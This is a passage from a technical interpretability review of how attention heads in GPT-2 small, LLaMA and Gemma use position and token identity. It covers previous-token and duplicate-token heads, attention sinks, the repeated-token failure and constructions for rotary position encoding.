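A token whose position has a tenth of another's kernel weight can thus receive equal attention if its content factor is ten times larger. The kernel can also depend on the current token, through the query, but Gibson found that this dependence is weak and that the kernel mostly keeps its shape as it moves with the current position.

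The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer have three shapes. Local kernels concentrate on about the last five tokens, slowly decaying kernels fall off over about 50 tokens, and uniform kernels are nearly flat. Together with Kamoda and colleagues' AUROC values, these shapes give a short profile of every head in the layer.

| Head | Kernel | AUROC for word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Local | 0.88 |
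| 0.4 | Local | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | Local | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | Slowly decaying | 0.79 |
| 0.0 | Slowly decaying | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | Slowly decaying | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | Slowly decaying | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | Slowly decaying | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | Slowly decaying | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | Slowly decaying | 0.40 |
| 0.11 | Uniform | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | Uniform | 0.29 |

All three local heads favour common word pairs, which fits a role in joining words. Head 0.11 has the second-highest AUROC, but its flat kernel does not favour the adjacent position, so its preference for common pairs probably serves some other purpose. The kernels may also explain why head 0.1, despite its strong same-token diagonal, had a much lower duplicate score than head 0.5 in the random-token survey. The copies in that test were 100 tokens back. Head 0.5's kernel still reaches that far, while head 0.1's has mostly decayed.

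The effective token count summarises the width of a kernel:

N = 1 / Σⱼ pos(j)²

A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a count of m, so a perfect previous-token kernel has a count of 1. For comparison, the steepest ALiBi slope in the eight-head scheme gives a count of about 4. Heads in later layers often put surplus attention on the start of the text, so the calculation leaves out roughly the first five positions.

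Later layers also lack an exact position part. Averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 web texts gives an estimate, assuming that average content is the same at every position. By this estimate, GPT-2 small has many broad kernels in layer 1 and many local ones in layers 2 and 3, which also contain several of its best-known previous-token heads. A similar sequence appears in GPT-2 medium and, less clearly, in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 small's induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected of heads that find their target by its content. The estimates use texts of different lengths, from 128 tokens for GPT-2 large to 512 for GPT-2 small. A flat kernel's count equals the text length, so large counts are not comparable between models.

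### The limits of an exact split

Even in the first layer, position and content are not perfectly separate, because σ depends on both. Gibson reports that the length of the combined vector varies by about 20% either way as the token changes at a fixed position. The approximation still works well, typically moving only about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions for the six slowly decaying heads in the study. One reason is that token vectors and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.15. Another is that the length of the position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 positions, as Gibson (2025) shows in a separate note.

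The first position is an exception. Kamoda and colleagues found that its vector has an unusually high variance, so layer normalisation divides its score by a larger number. In the heads they examined, that score is negative, so the division brings it closer to zero and raises attention to the first token. They interpret this as a kind of switch that makes the first token an attention sink. But in long texts, the bias–position slope can give tokens near the current one higher scores than the first token. The last position is also unusual, with position–position scores that are flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that it received too little training, since GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and is never trained to predict a 1,025th.

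From layer 1 onwards, the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads and MLPs, and the original position vectors no longer describe how the model represents position. If GPT-2 small is given a single token repeated 1,024 times, any difference between positions in the residual stream must be positional, because the content is the same everywhere. Subtracting the average over positions leaves extended position vectors, which are almost the same whichever token the prompt repeats. At layer 2 they form a different spiral from the original position vectors, although the two spirals lie in nearly the same three-dimensional space, with angles of only 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces. Multiplying layer 2's weights by the original position vectors would therefore give misleading scores.

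Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, confirmed the importance of this change with interventions. They studied the attention sink, which is the high attention from later layers to the first position. It averaged 0.563 in their 40-token test texts. The first-layer MLP adds a processed version of the position vector to the residual stream. Swapping the processed signals of the first two positions reduced attention to the first position to 0.035, whereas swapping the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 0.557. Setting every query bias to zero reduced it to 0.251, so the query bias that produces the slope in the first layer also contributes to the sink in later layers. These tests concern the sink, not previous-token heads, but they show directly that later layers can depend on processed position signals rather than raw ones.

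In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) identified five attention heads in layers 1 and 2 that also contribute to the processed signal, by copying the absolute position of the token they attend to. For a given current token, 90% to 99% of the variation in these heads' output lies in the position dimensions. Head 1.2 usually attends to the preceding token, head 1.10 attends broadly, and the other three attend to the start marker.

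### Smooth vectors cannot point to one position

An obvious design for a previous-token head is a table lookup, in which each position's query matches only the key of the position before it. A small enough model can learn this design. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a transformer trained with 32 tokens and 32 positions. The largest values in its grid of position–position scores lie just below the main diagonal, in the entries that pair each position with the previous one.

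GPT-2's position vectors are too smooth for such a lookup to work well. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) estimated the position component at every layer by averaging the residual stream over thousands of texts. In GPT-2, this component occupies about 11 of the 768 dimensions, and the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the variation in the dot products between positions. Neighbouring positions therefore have almost the same vector, so a query that matches one also matches the next.

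Song and Zhong argue that this smoothness makes attention local, because a position score that peaks at the current token and changes gradually must also be high for nearby tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position score peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions. When they split the scores of individual heads into position and content parts, the position part accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens and the content part for attention to identical ones. This supports a positional explanation of local heads, but a smooth peak at the current token cannot put 99% of the attention on the previous token.

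A direct test of whether GPT-2 relies on precise lookup is to blur the position vectors by replacing each group of ten consecutive vectors with their average. This makes the ten positions in each group indistinguishable at the input, but the model's output barely changes. On a prompt that quotes a phrase and then starts to repeat it, GPT-2 small still assigns the correct next word a probability of more than 99%. The attention patterns of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 also stay almost the same. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. In the first two layers, blurring noticeably affects mainly heads 0.4 and 0.7, two of the three heads with local kernels.

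If the input does not supply the exact order of nearby tokens, the causal mask must supply it, as Haviv and colleagues conjectured for NoPE models. Early heads would then write information about the order to the residual stream, where later layers could use it. A second experiment prevents every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 but leaves the position vectors intact. This disrupts head 4.11's pattern, so the head depends on information that earlier heads have moved. The experiment does not show what kind of information this is, because the intervention interferes with both the broad heads and the previous-token heads in layers 0 to 3.

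### A slope with the current token removed

To find the preceding token, head 2.2 gives later tokens near the current position higher raw scores, before masking and softmax, than earlier ones. This includes tokens after the current one. The query points along the spiral in the direction of increasing position, rather than at a particular position. This separates neighbours better, because each step along the curve changes the score as much as possible. The mask then removes everything after the current token, which would leave the current token with the highest score.

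A second feature of the scores prevents this. The scores are clearly lower along the main diagonal, where each token is compared with itself, than on either side. The head gives less attention to tokens whose vectors match the current token's, the opposite of what a duplicate-token head does. Because the current token's score is lower, the preceding token has the highest score.

A simplified formula captures the combination. Suppose the score rises by a per position and falls by m when the attended token matches the current one:

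s(i, j) = a·j − m·[tⱼ = tᵢ]

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The preceding token scores higher than the current one if a(i − 1) > a·i − m, which simplifies to m > a. The table gives the resulting attention weights in a long text for the illustrative values a = 1 and m = 3.

| | Three back | Two back | Previous token | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 3% | 9% | 23% | 63% |
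| Slope and reduced self-attention | 8% | 21% | 58% | 8% |
| The same, with the last two tokens identical | 18% | 48% | 6% | 18% |

The last row shows how the method fails when the previous token is the same as the current one, as in "had had". The head lowers both tokens' scores by m, so the previous token still scores below the current one. The token two back scores highest if a(i − 2) > a·i − m, which simplifies to m > 2a, as in the table. If m is smaller, the current token scores highest. In the simplified formula, the method therefore always fails on doubled tokens. The failure also occurs in GPT-2 small, where even head 4.11 has trouble attending to the preceding token after an immediate repetition. Random-token surveys would rarely detect it, because they almost never place two identical tokens next to each other.

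This mechanism uses both position and content, although the head's attention looks purely positional. The slope comes from position, and a comparison of tokens removes the current token. Six early heads (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7) have the same dark diagonal in their attention scores. The slope makes them only approximate previous-token heads. In the simplified formula, if m is large enough to eliminate the current token, the previous token's share is 1 − exp(−a), where a is the slope. A share of 0.485, which is head 2.2's score on random tokens, requires a slope of about 0.7 per position. Head 4.11's score of 0.988 would require a slope of 4.4.

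Adler and colleagues measured how much attention each type of token pays to every other type, on average, over a large corpus, and used these averages to predict the heads' average output. The predictions were accurate for four heads they label previous-token heads, 0.7, 1.0, 2.3 and 2.5. They attribute this accuracy to how such heads work: if a head always attends one token back, its average output depends only on which words tend to follow which. A head that selected likely predecessors by their identity could produce similar averages, so the result does not show whether the heads' attention depends on position or content.

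### Head 4.11 and the copied word

Head 4.11 is much more precise and works differently. Its raw scores have a bright line just below the main diagonal and no dark line on it, so the preceding token gets a high score itself, rather than standing out only because the current token's score is low. Smooth position vectors cannot produce such a narrow peak, so the head must be using what earlier heads wrote, most likely through Q-composition. An early previous-token head copies information about token i − 1 into the residual stream at i, and head 4.11's query then contains something that matches the key at i − 1. Several imprecise signals could combine into a precise one this way.

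Blurring the position information at different depths supports this account. Averaging the extended position vectors in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly disrupts head 2.2, but doing so just before layer 4 has little effect on head 4.11. By then the early heads have already run, and head 4.11 no longer needs fine position information. This comparison relies on visual inspection of attention patterns, and it does not establish how much each of the six early heads contributes, which could be tested by removing them one at a time.

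An edit to head 4.11's attention shows that later layers use its output for copying. The prompt leads GPT-2 small to repeat a phrase containing "ninja turtle", and after the second "ninja" the model predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. An induction head finds this word by attending to the token that has "ninja" before it. The edit makes "pirate", another word in the phrase, attend to "ninja" in head 4.11 as if "ninja" were the preceding token. With this edit and the head's output doubled, the model predicts "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%.

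Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, probably because the early previous-token heads still mark "turtle" as the word after "ninja" and later layers also read their output. Head 4.11 is therefore the most precise source of information about the preceding token, but not the only one. Because the experiment used one prompt and doubled the head's normal output, it shows that head 4.11 can redirect copying but doesn't show that copying normally depends on it.

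### Models without GPT-2's position vectors and biases

Parts of this analysis do not carry over to newer models. Kamoda and colleagues note that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias vectors in these layers, which removes both bias terms and, with them, the learned slope. In Song and Zhong's measurements on web text, the position component's size relative to the whole residual vector is 0.84 in GPT-2, compared with 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2, neither of which adds a position vector at the input.

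Positional kernels are easy to compute for ALiBi because its distance penalties are already separate from content. They are harder to compute for RoPE, where rotation lets position and content interact. Gibson notes that, for a fixed query, a RoPE head could attend more to one token than another at even positions and less at odd ones. Such a head might find duplicates at some positions and do something else at others, and a preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule this out.

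## Heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token

A duplicate-token head can work in the first layer, because a token's identity is in the residual stream from the start. In GPT-2 small, heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 attend to earlier copies in the first layer, and head 3.0 does so in a later layer. These heads differ in how far back they attend, how strictly they require tokens to match, and where they attend when a token has no earlier copy.

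### How a token matches itself

A first-layer head compares two tokens through the term eᵢᵀ W eⱼ. If its query and key matrices are similar, each token's query and key vectors are nearly the same. Among vectors of equal length, a vector has its largest dot product with itself, so each token's query scores highest with its own key. This produces the bright diagonal in head 0.1's grid of token–token scores. The head has only 64 dimensions for about 50,000 vocabulary entries, so some different tokens must have similar vectors and score almost as high as true copies.

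The causal mask lets a token attend to its own position, so the current token also matches itself. Suppose a match raises the score by m, position has no effect, and c of the n visible tokens are copies, counting the current one. Each copy then receives

A = exp m / (c exp m + n − c)

With n = 100 and m = 8, a token with no earlier copy gives 97% of its attention to itself. With one earlier copy, the two positions receive 49% each, and with four, each of the five positions receives 20%. The current token therefore serves as a default target, and a head that treats all copies alike cannot give a single earlier copy more than half its attention.

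Two heads exceed that limit in the random-token survey. Head 0.5 gives 0.703 of its attention to the earlier copy, and head 3.0 gives 0.660. Head 0.5 is in the first layer, where the two copies differ only in position, so its position terms must favour the earlier copy in this test. This may be because all the earlier copies fall within the first 100 positions, where GPT-2's position vectors vary most in length. By layer 3, earlier heads have also written different information to the two copies' residual streams, and head 3.0 could use that difference.

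### Validation on random tokens

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified heads 0.1 and 3.0 using unfinished sentences that repeat one of two names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave". Both heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and their output helps later heads avoid repeating "John". Because attention in such sentences could also depend on grammar or on both tokens being names, the study also used repeated random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had two of the three highest duplicate scores in that test.

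This ranking doesn't show how large the gap is. Head 0.1 scored only 0.133 in the later survey, and the strongest head in that survey, 0.5, is not part of the published name circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* lists two checks left undone for lack of time: whether the QK matrix acts as a "collision detector" for identical tokens, and whether the OV circuit copies position information. Kamoda and colleagues later did the first check for head 0.1 in their weight analysis.

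Head 0.1 does not seem to match only names. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found it in circuits that continue sequences such as lists of numbers. The head had no particular effect on the sequence members, and probably responded to the other words that the prompts repeat.

The name circuit includes a third duplicate-token head, 0.10, which *Interpretability in the Wild* calls "fuzzy" because it also attends to tokens between the two names. The head fails the random-token test. On web text it attends strongly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier copy.

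This could be because the head attends only to nearby copies, or because it attends more strongly to repeated names than to other repeated tokens. The copies in the random-token test are 100 tokens back, while the two occurrences of "John" are only six tokens apart. On web text, head 0.10 attends to copies within a short range, and only about a quarter of its attention goes to repeats. Testing random tokens repeated at short distances and names repeated at long distances would distinguish between the two explanations.

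### Nearby and distant copies

The positional kernels of heads 0.1 and 0.10 decay with distance, so both favour nearby copies, while head 0.5's kernel is almost flat. Attention measurements show the same difference between heads 0.1 and 0.5. Balogh (2026) used 100 short sentences in *The Anxiety of Influence*, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The table compares average attention to the earlier copy in these sentences with the random-token scores.

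| Head | Copy a few tokens back | Copy 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.703 |
| 1.11 | 0.478 | 0.042 or less |
| 3.0 | 0.277 | 0.660 |

Both of head 0.1's values fit a simple model in which the head divides its attention between the current token and one copy, and the copy's score falls by a for each token of distance. The copy's share at distance d is then 1 / (1 + exp(a·d)). A share of 0.133 at 100 tokens requires a slope of about 0.019, which predicts a share of 0.47 at six tokens, close to the measured 0.478.

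The difference in reach may explain why the name circuit includes heads 0.1 and 0.10 but not head 0.5. A head with a flat kernel seems better suited to terms that recur across a long passage.

### What the OV circuit can write

A duplicate-token head could pass on three facts: that an earlier copy exists, which token it was, and where it stood. Suppose a first-layer head attends only to copies of token t, at positions j₁, j₂ and so on, including the current position, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one. Leaving aside layer normalisation, it writes

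W_OV e_t + Σₖ wₖ W_OV p_{jₖ}

The first term identifies the token. It is the same whether or not an earlier copy exists, because a token without one attends to itself, so this term cannot signal a repeat. The second term is a weighted average of the copies' positions. Compared with a first occurrence at position i, a repeat changes the output by

Σₖ wₖ W_OV (p_{jₖ} − pᵢ)

This difference has to convey both that an earlier copy exists and where it is. It is small for nearby copies, because GPT-2's neighbouring position vectors are almost the same. In the name task, later heads rely mostly on this positional information. But if a head attends to the start marker when it finds no copy, it writes the token term only for repeated tokens, so that term alone can signal that a copy exists.

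Some neurons in the first MLP use the positional term from head 0.5. For these neurons, the head's positional contribution f decreases almost linearly with position and crosses zero at about position 500. If a token first occurs at position 500, the head contributes f(500). If the same token also occurred at position 200, the head attends to both positions and contributes (f(200) + f(500)) / 2, which is larger than f(500).

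This alone does not detect repeats, because a new token at position 100 contributes f(100), which is larger still. Other heads correct this problem for neuron 1168, one of 3,072 in the layer. Most first-layer heads attend only to the last 30 or so tokens, so their positional contribution depends on the current position and offsets the slope of head 0.5. After the first 200 tokens, the combined contribution for a new token averages about −0.2, regardless of its position. Copies at an average distance of 100 tokens back add about 1.0.

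Neuron 1168 therefore responds more strongly the further back the copies are. The tokens that activate it most strongly include key terms that occur about once a paragraph, but not very common words, whose copies are too close together. This account leaves out how token identity affects the neuron, and nobody has shown that later layers use its output.

The neuron also illustrates a weakness of ablation. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages at the same position would preserve their positional contribution. A researcher using this test would then attribute the neuron's behaviour only to head 0.5, and perhaps head 0.1, although it also depends on the other heads.

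### Early heads as Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure, introduced in 1970, for testing whether an item belongs to a set. It starts with m bits set to 0. Each added item sets up to k of them to 1, at places chosen by k hash functions, which scatter items across the array. To test an item, the filter looks up that item's bits. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set the same bits, which produces a false positive. After n items, the false-positive rate is approximately

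p ≈ (1 − exp(−kn/m))ᵏ

Balogh proposed that some of GPT-2 small's early heads work in a similar way, with the earlier tokens as the set and the current token as the item to test. In the short sentences, attention from a repeated word to its earlier copy was 51 to 146 times as strong as attention from a unique word to a random earlier position in heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0. The next-highest head had a ratio of 2.7. On 761 Wikipedia passages, the four heads' ratios were lower, at 15 to 54, but fewer than 1% of repeats had less than 0.01 of their attention on their first occurrence.

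To measure capacity, Balogh kept the text at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens in its first part, and then presented new tokens. A new token counted as a false positive if more than 0.1 of its attention went to the earlier text.

| Different tokens | Head 1.11 | Head 0.1 | Head 0.5 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
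| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

For head 1.11, the formula fits almost perfectly with a capacity of about 5 bits and k = 0.86 hash functions. This is weak evidence for the Bloom filter model, because three of the five measurements are 100%, which leaves two informative points to fit two parameters. The fitted k is also impossible for a real filter, which needs at least one hash function.

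The formula does not describe heads 0.1 and 0.5. A 64-bit filter, with one bit for each of the head's dimensions, would give false positives more than 94% of the time with 180 items. Attention does not have this limit, because the model keeps a separate key for each earlier token instead of storing all the tokens in one array. Head 1.11's curve could rise simply because a text with more distinct tokens is more likely to contain one similar to the new token.

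A second experiment supports an explanation based on similarity. In sentences that repeat a word, Balogh replaced the second occurrence with words whose input vectors varied in similarity to the original word's. For "chapter", the replacements included "sections" (cosine similarity 0.9), "trilogy" (0.5) and "sulfur" (0.1). At a similarity of 0.9, the false-positive rate was 37% for head 0.5, 58% for head 0.1 and 85% for head 1.11. At a similarity of 0.5, the rate was zero for head 0.5 but still 17% for head 1.11. Synonyms triggered head 1.11 in 15% of cases and head 0.5 in none.

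A head that matches tokens by dot product should show this gradual decline, but an ordinary Bloom filter's errors do not depend on similarity. Balogh therefore compares the heads to a variant whose hash functions map similar items to the same positions. Even head 0.5, the strictest of the four, treats some very common tokens, such as the full stop, the comma and "and", as copies of one another.

Two ablation methods give conflicting evidence about whether the four heads matter specifically for repeated words. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Setting the outputs to zero raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and lowered it by 0.3% on the others. Balogh considers the first method more reliable and concludes that the heads also contribute to processing new tokens.

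### The disputed label of head 3.0

Balogh reclassified head 3.0 as a "prefix-attention head", one that attends to all earlier text, because it gave false positives for every new token in the controlled capacity test, as did ordinary heads used for comparison. It also ranked only 50th of 144 heads by duplicate score. An earlier version of the test had given it a capacity of 59 bits, but that version increased the length of the text along with the number of different tokens, and the controlled test showed that length explained the curve.

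The control refutes the capacity estimate, but it is only weak evidence against the duplicate-token label. The test counts any attention to earlier text, so a head that attends to the first token when it finds no copy could fail as badly as a head that attends to everything. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 avoid this problem because they attend to the current token by default.

Other results from Balogh suggest that head 3.0 is selective. Its attention to repeated words was 51 times the baseline, and its false-positive rate in the similarity experiment fell from 59% to zero as similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.4. The rank of 50th conflicts with its place among the top three in *Interpretability in the Wild* and its score of 0.660 in the later survey. *Talking Heads* (2024) also treats it as a duplicate-token head, whose output becomes part of the values of head 7.9. The older label therefore has better support.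 Recording where head 3.0 attends when a token has no earlier copy would be a more direct test.

Head 3.0 depends on more than token identity. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined sentences that repeat both names. In the full model, head 3.0 attends about equally to the earlier copies of the two names, but in the isolated name circuit it attends more to the subject's. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 behave almost identically in both settings, as expected, because no other head runs before them.

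### Long runs of one token

Comparing tokens by identity can fail when a text repeats one token hundreds of times. Models asked to repeat a word sometimes drift into unrelated text, and ChatGPT has revealed memorised training data this way. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

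Some first-layer heads in LLaMA-2 do the opposite of duplicate-token heads and attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. GPT-2's early previous-token heads also give less attention to matching tokens. The first token in a text has nothing else to attend to, so it must attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. Neurons in the next layer detect this output and greatly enlarge the token's residual vector, which makes later layers attend to it.

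A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same output. RoPE does not change the values, so every copy has the same value vector v. Suppose k other tokens come before the run, each scores δ higher than the repeated token, and distance has no effect. After n repeats, the other tokens' combined share of attention is

k exp δ / (k exp δ + n)

With k = 5 and δ = 3, this share is 50% after 100 repeats and 9% after 1,000. The head's output therefore approaches v, its output when the token stands alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole transformer, showing that the representation of the run's last token converges to that of the same token on its own as the run grows. The proof covers position encodings that are bounded and affect only queries and keys, such as RoPE, so it does not apply to GPT-2's position embeddings, which also affect the values.

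The number of repeats needed to create a false sink varies between models:

| Model | Repeats |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Interventions support this explanation. Setting the responsible neurons to zero shrank the enlarged vectors of both the first token and the repeats. Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that holds one neuron's activation at its value for the second token in the text. The patch stopped the drift in their examples and changed scores on five benchmarks by less than two percentage points in each of three models.

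Different LLaMA-2 heads handle different groups of tokens. Two different tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" and "Com", also produced enlarged vectors, so exact repetition is not necessary. Some tokens, including "dust", created no sink no matter how often they occurred. The other models have similar neurons, but Yona and colleagues observed this first-layer behaviour only in LLaMA-2.

### Duplicate-token heads in other models

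Evidence from models other than GPT-2 small is limited, and most of it consists of attention patterns, as with the five high-scoring heads in Qwen2-0.5B. Using the criteria from the short sentences, Balogh counted three heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and four in Pythia-160M, all in the first two-thirds of each model. The reported capacity results cover only GPT-2 small, so the other counts may include heads that would fail the capacity test, as head 3.0 did.

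Other studies show that some models use such heads for particular tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that head 6.4 of GPT-2 medium attends from the second mention of an object to the first in a task that asks for the object's colour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the name task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found duplicate-token heads in the circuits of the larger models but not in that of Pythia-160M. If Balogh's four heads in Pythia-160M are genuine duplicate-token heads, the model's circuit for the name task does not rely on them.

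Two surveys could have found more examples but were poorly suited to doing so. Xu included a duplicate-token class, but none of the 30 most specialised heads in a GPT-2-style model, Pythia-160M or Pythia-410M fell into it. Xu labelled between 9 and 14 heads in each model "self" instead. Each head's label came from its most selective pattern, so a head like 0.1, which attends less to a distant copy than to the current token, would also count as "self". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a later study of the name task in three models with about a billion active parameters, tested four types of head but not duplicate-token heads.

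RoPE also limits what a first-layer duplicate-token head can pass on. First-layer values contain no position information, so a head that attends only to copies of the current token, including itself, writes W_OV e_t whether or not the token has occurred before. To signal a repeat, the head would have to attend to something else by default, such as the start marker, or be in a later layer. The strongest duplicate-token heads in Qwen2-0.5B, which uses RoPE, are in layers 1 to 12. This is consistent with the constraint, but no published weight analysis has tested the explanation.

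## Proofs and measurements for rotary position encoding

GPT-2's heads find the preceding token indirectly, with help from the causal mask and earlier heads. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, makes this much simpler because a single first-layer head can attend to the token any fixed distance back, whatever the tokens are. Proofs show that such a head can be built, but we have to measure a trained model to learn whether it contains one and how closely that head follows the proof.

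### A head for any offset

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Plane l turns by gₗ radians per token. In the standard design, these frequencies fall from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000:

gₗ = 10,000^(−2(l − 1)/d), for l from 1 to d/2

Before division by √d, the attention score is a sum over the planes:

s(i, j) = Σₗ |qᵢₗ| |kⱼₗ| cos(gₗ(i − j) − φₗ)

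Here |qᵢₗ| and |kⱼₗ| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φₗ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before rotation.

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to construct a previous-token head. Before rotation, all keys are the same vector, and every query is that vector turned back by one step in each plane. RoPE turns the query at position i forward by i steps, so it ends up i − 1 steps ahead of the shared vector. RoPE also turns the key at position i − 1 forward by i − 1 steps, so the two point in the same direction.

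Turning the query back by Δ steps instead gives a head with an offset of Δ. If cₗ is the squared length of the shared vector in plane l, the score becomes

s(i, j) = Σₗ cₗ cos(gₗ(i − j − Δ))

At a distance of Δ, every cosine equals 1. No other distance gives the same total, because a whole number of steps never adds up to a whole number of turns. Lengthening the vectors widens the gap between the target's score and the others, so for any fixed text length the head can bring its attention to the target arbitrarily close to 1.

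The construction also challenges a common explanation of why RoPE works, which is that it makes attention decay with distance, as Su and colleagues had argued it does. Barbero and colleagues show that this decay happens when queries and keys are aligned. Random queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance, so RoPE does not necessarily make a head attend more to nearby tokens.

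### Why one frequency is not enough

A head could in principle use only the fastest plane, which turns 1 radian per token. With the query turned back by one step, the score at offset 1 is cos 0 = 1, and at offsets 0 and 2 it is cos 1 = 0.54. But a full turn takes about 6.3 tokens, so the score rises again to 0.96 at offset 7. At offset 45, the plane has made almost exactly seven full turns since offset 1, and the score is 0.9998.

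Adding slower planes separates these distant rivals from the target. The table gives the average cosine when each plane has equal weight.

| Offset | 1 radian | 1 and 0.1 radian | 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.540 | 0.768 | 0.845 |
| 7 | 0.960 | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.346 | 0.532 |
| 64 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.931 |

The one-plane head needs a target score of about 29,000 after scaling to keep every other position within 100 positions at or below 1% of the target's attention. The three-plane head needs a score of about 67. The proof covers both heads, but only the three-plane head's score is realistic.

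Slow planes barely distinguish neighbouring tokens. If a head with 128 planes weighted them all equally, offsets 0 and 2 would score about 0.97 times as high as offset 1. A good previous-token head should therefore rely mainly on several fast planes.

### What a single head cannot do without position encoding

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head in a NoPE model cannot form the previous-token pattern. The proof uses a text with a start marker followed by the same token twice. In the first layer, both copies have the same vector and therefore the same key. From the last position, they receive equal scores, so each gets

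A = 1 / (2 + exp(s_start − s_copy))

which is always less than one half. A previous-token head would have to give nearly all its attention to the first copy. The same example rules out a head that always attends to its own position. RoPE avoids the problem by rotating the two identical keys by different amounts.

The argument applies to a single head acting directly on the token vectors. In later layers, two copies of a token can have different residual streams, because the causal mask lets the second copy attend to more tokens than the first. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) shows that three layers are enough for a complete induction circuit without position encoding.

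Their first layer recovers each token's absolute position, using a theorem by Kazemnejad and colleagues. One extra dimension of the token vectors is 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. A head that attends equally to all i visible positions averages this dimension to get 1/i. An MLP can then convert 1/i into i and write it to the residual stream. Once positions are available, the second layer can contain a previous-token head and the third an induction head.

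The second layer's head could, for example, use the score −c(j − i + 1)², which is highest at j = i − 1. Expanding the square gives 2c(i − 1)j − cj², plus a term that doesn't depend on j and so cancels in the softmax. An ordinary attention head can compute this score because it is a dot product between a query that depends on i and a key that contains j and j².

This is an existence proof, and the signal it relies on becomes very weak in long texts. At position 1,000, the values of 1/i for neighbouring positions differ by about one millionth. Barbero and colleagues likewise see a practical limitation in the theorem's reliance on universal approximation, the result that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function.

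### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

To find out which frequencies a trained model uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the query and key vectors in each plane of Google's open model Gemma 7B. The product of the two lengths is the most a plane can add to the attention score. Over ten Shakespeare quotations, the slowest-rotating planes had by far the longest vectors. The fastest planes mattered mostly in the first and last layers.

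Two of the 16 first-layer heads stood out for using the highest frequencies. Head 5 is a diagonal head, which attends from each token to itself, and head 8 is a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues could not explain why a model would need a diagonal head, since the residual stream already carries each token's information forward. They suggest it may be a training "bug". They also found a diagonal head that uses high frequencies in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

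They also compared each head's scores with the maximum that its query and key lengths allow, which a score reaches only if the rotated vectors point in the same direction. In a short example, head 5's scores for the current token were roughly 70% to 80% of the maximum. Head 8's scores for the preceding token were only 18% to 45%.

Head 8 therefore follows the construction only loosely, although Barbero and colleagues call the resemblance striking. They expected a larger gap for this head than for a diagonal head, because it has to learn a different rotation for each plane, while a diagonal head only has to make queries and keys equal. The partial alignment is enough for sharp attention. In the same example, the preceding token scored 11 to 30 points above the current token. With 100 positions, a token that leads every other token by 9.2 points receives 99% of the attention.

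Another Gemma head attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. It uses the fastest planes to locate the preceding position and slow planes to attend to the start marker by default. The start marker scores about 2, an apostrophe just before the current token about 7, and other tokens between 0 and −12.

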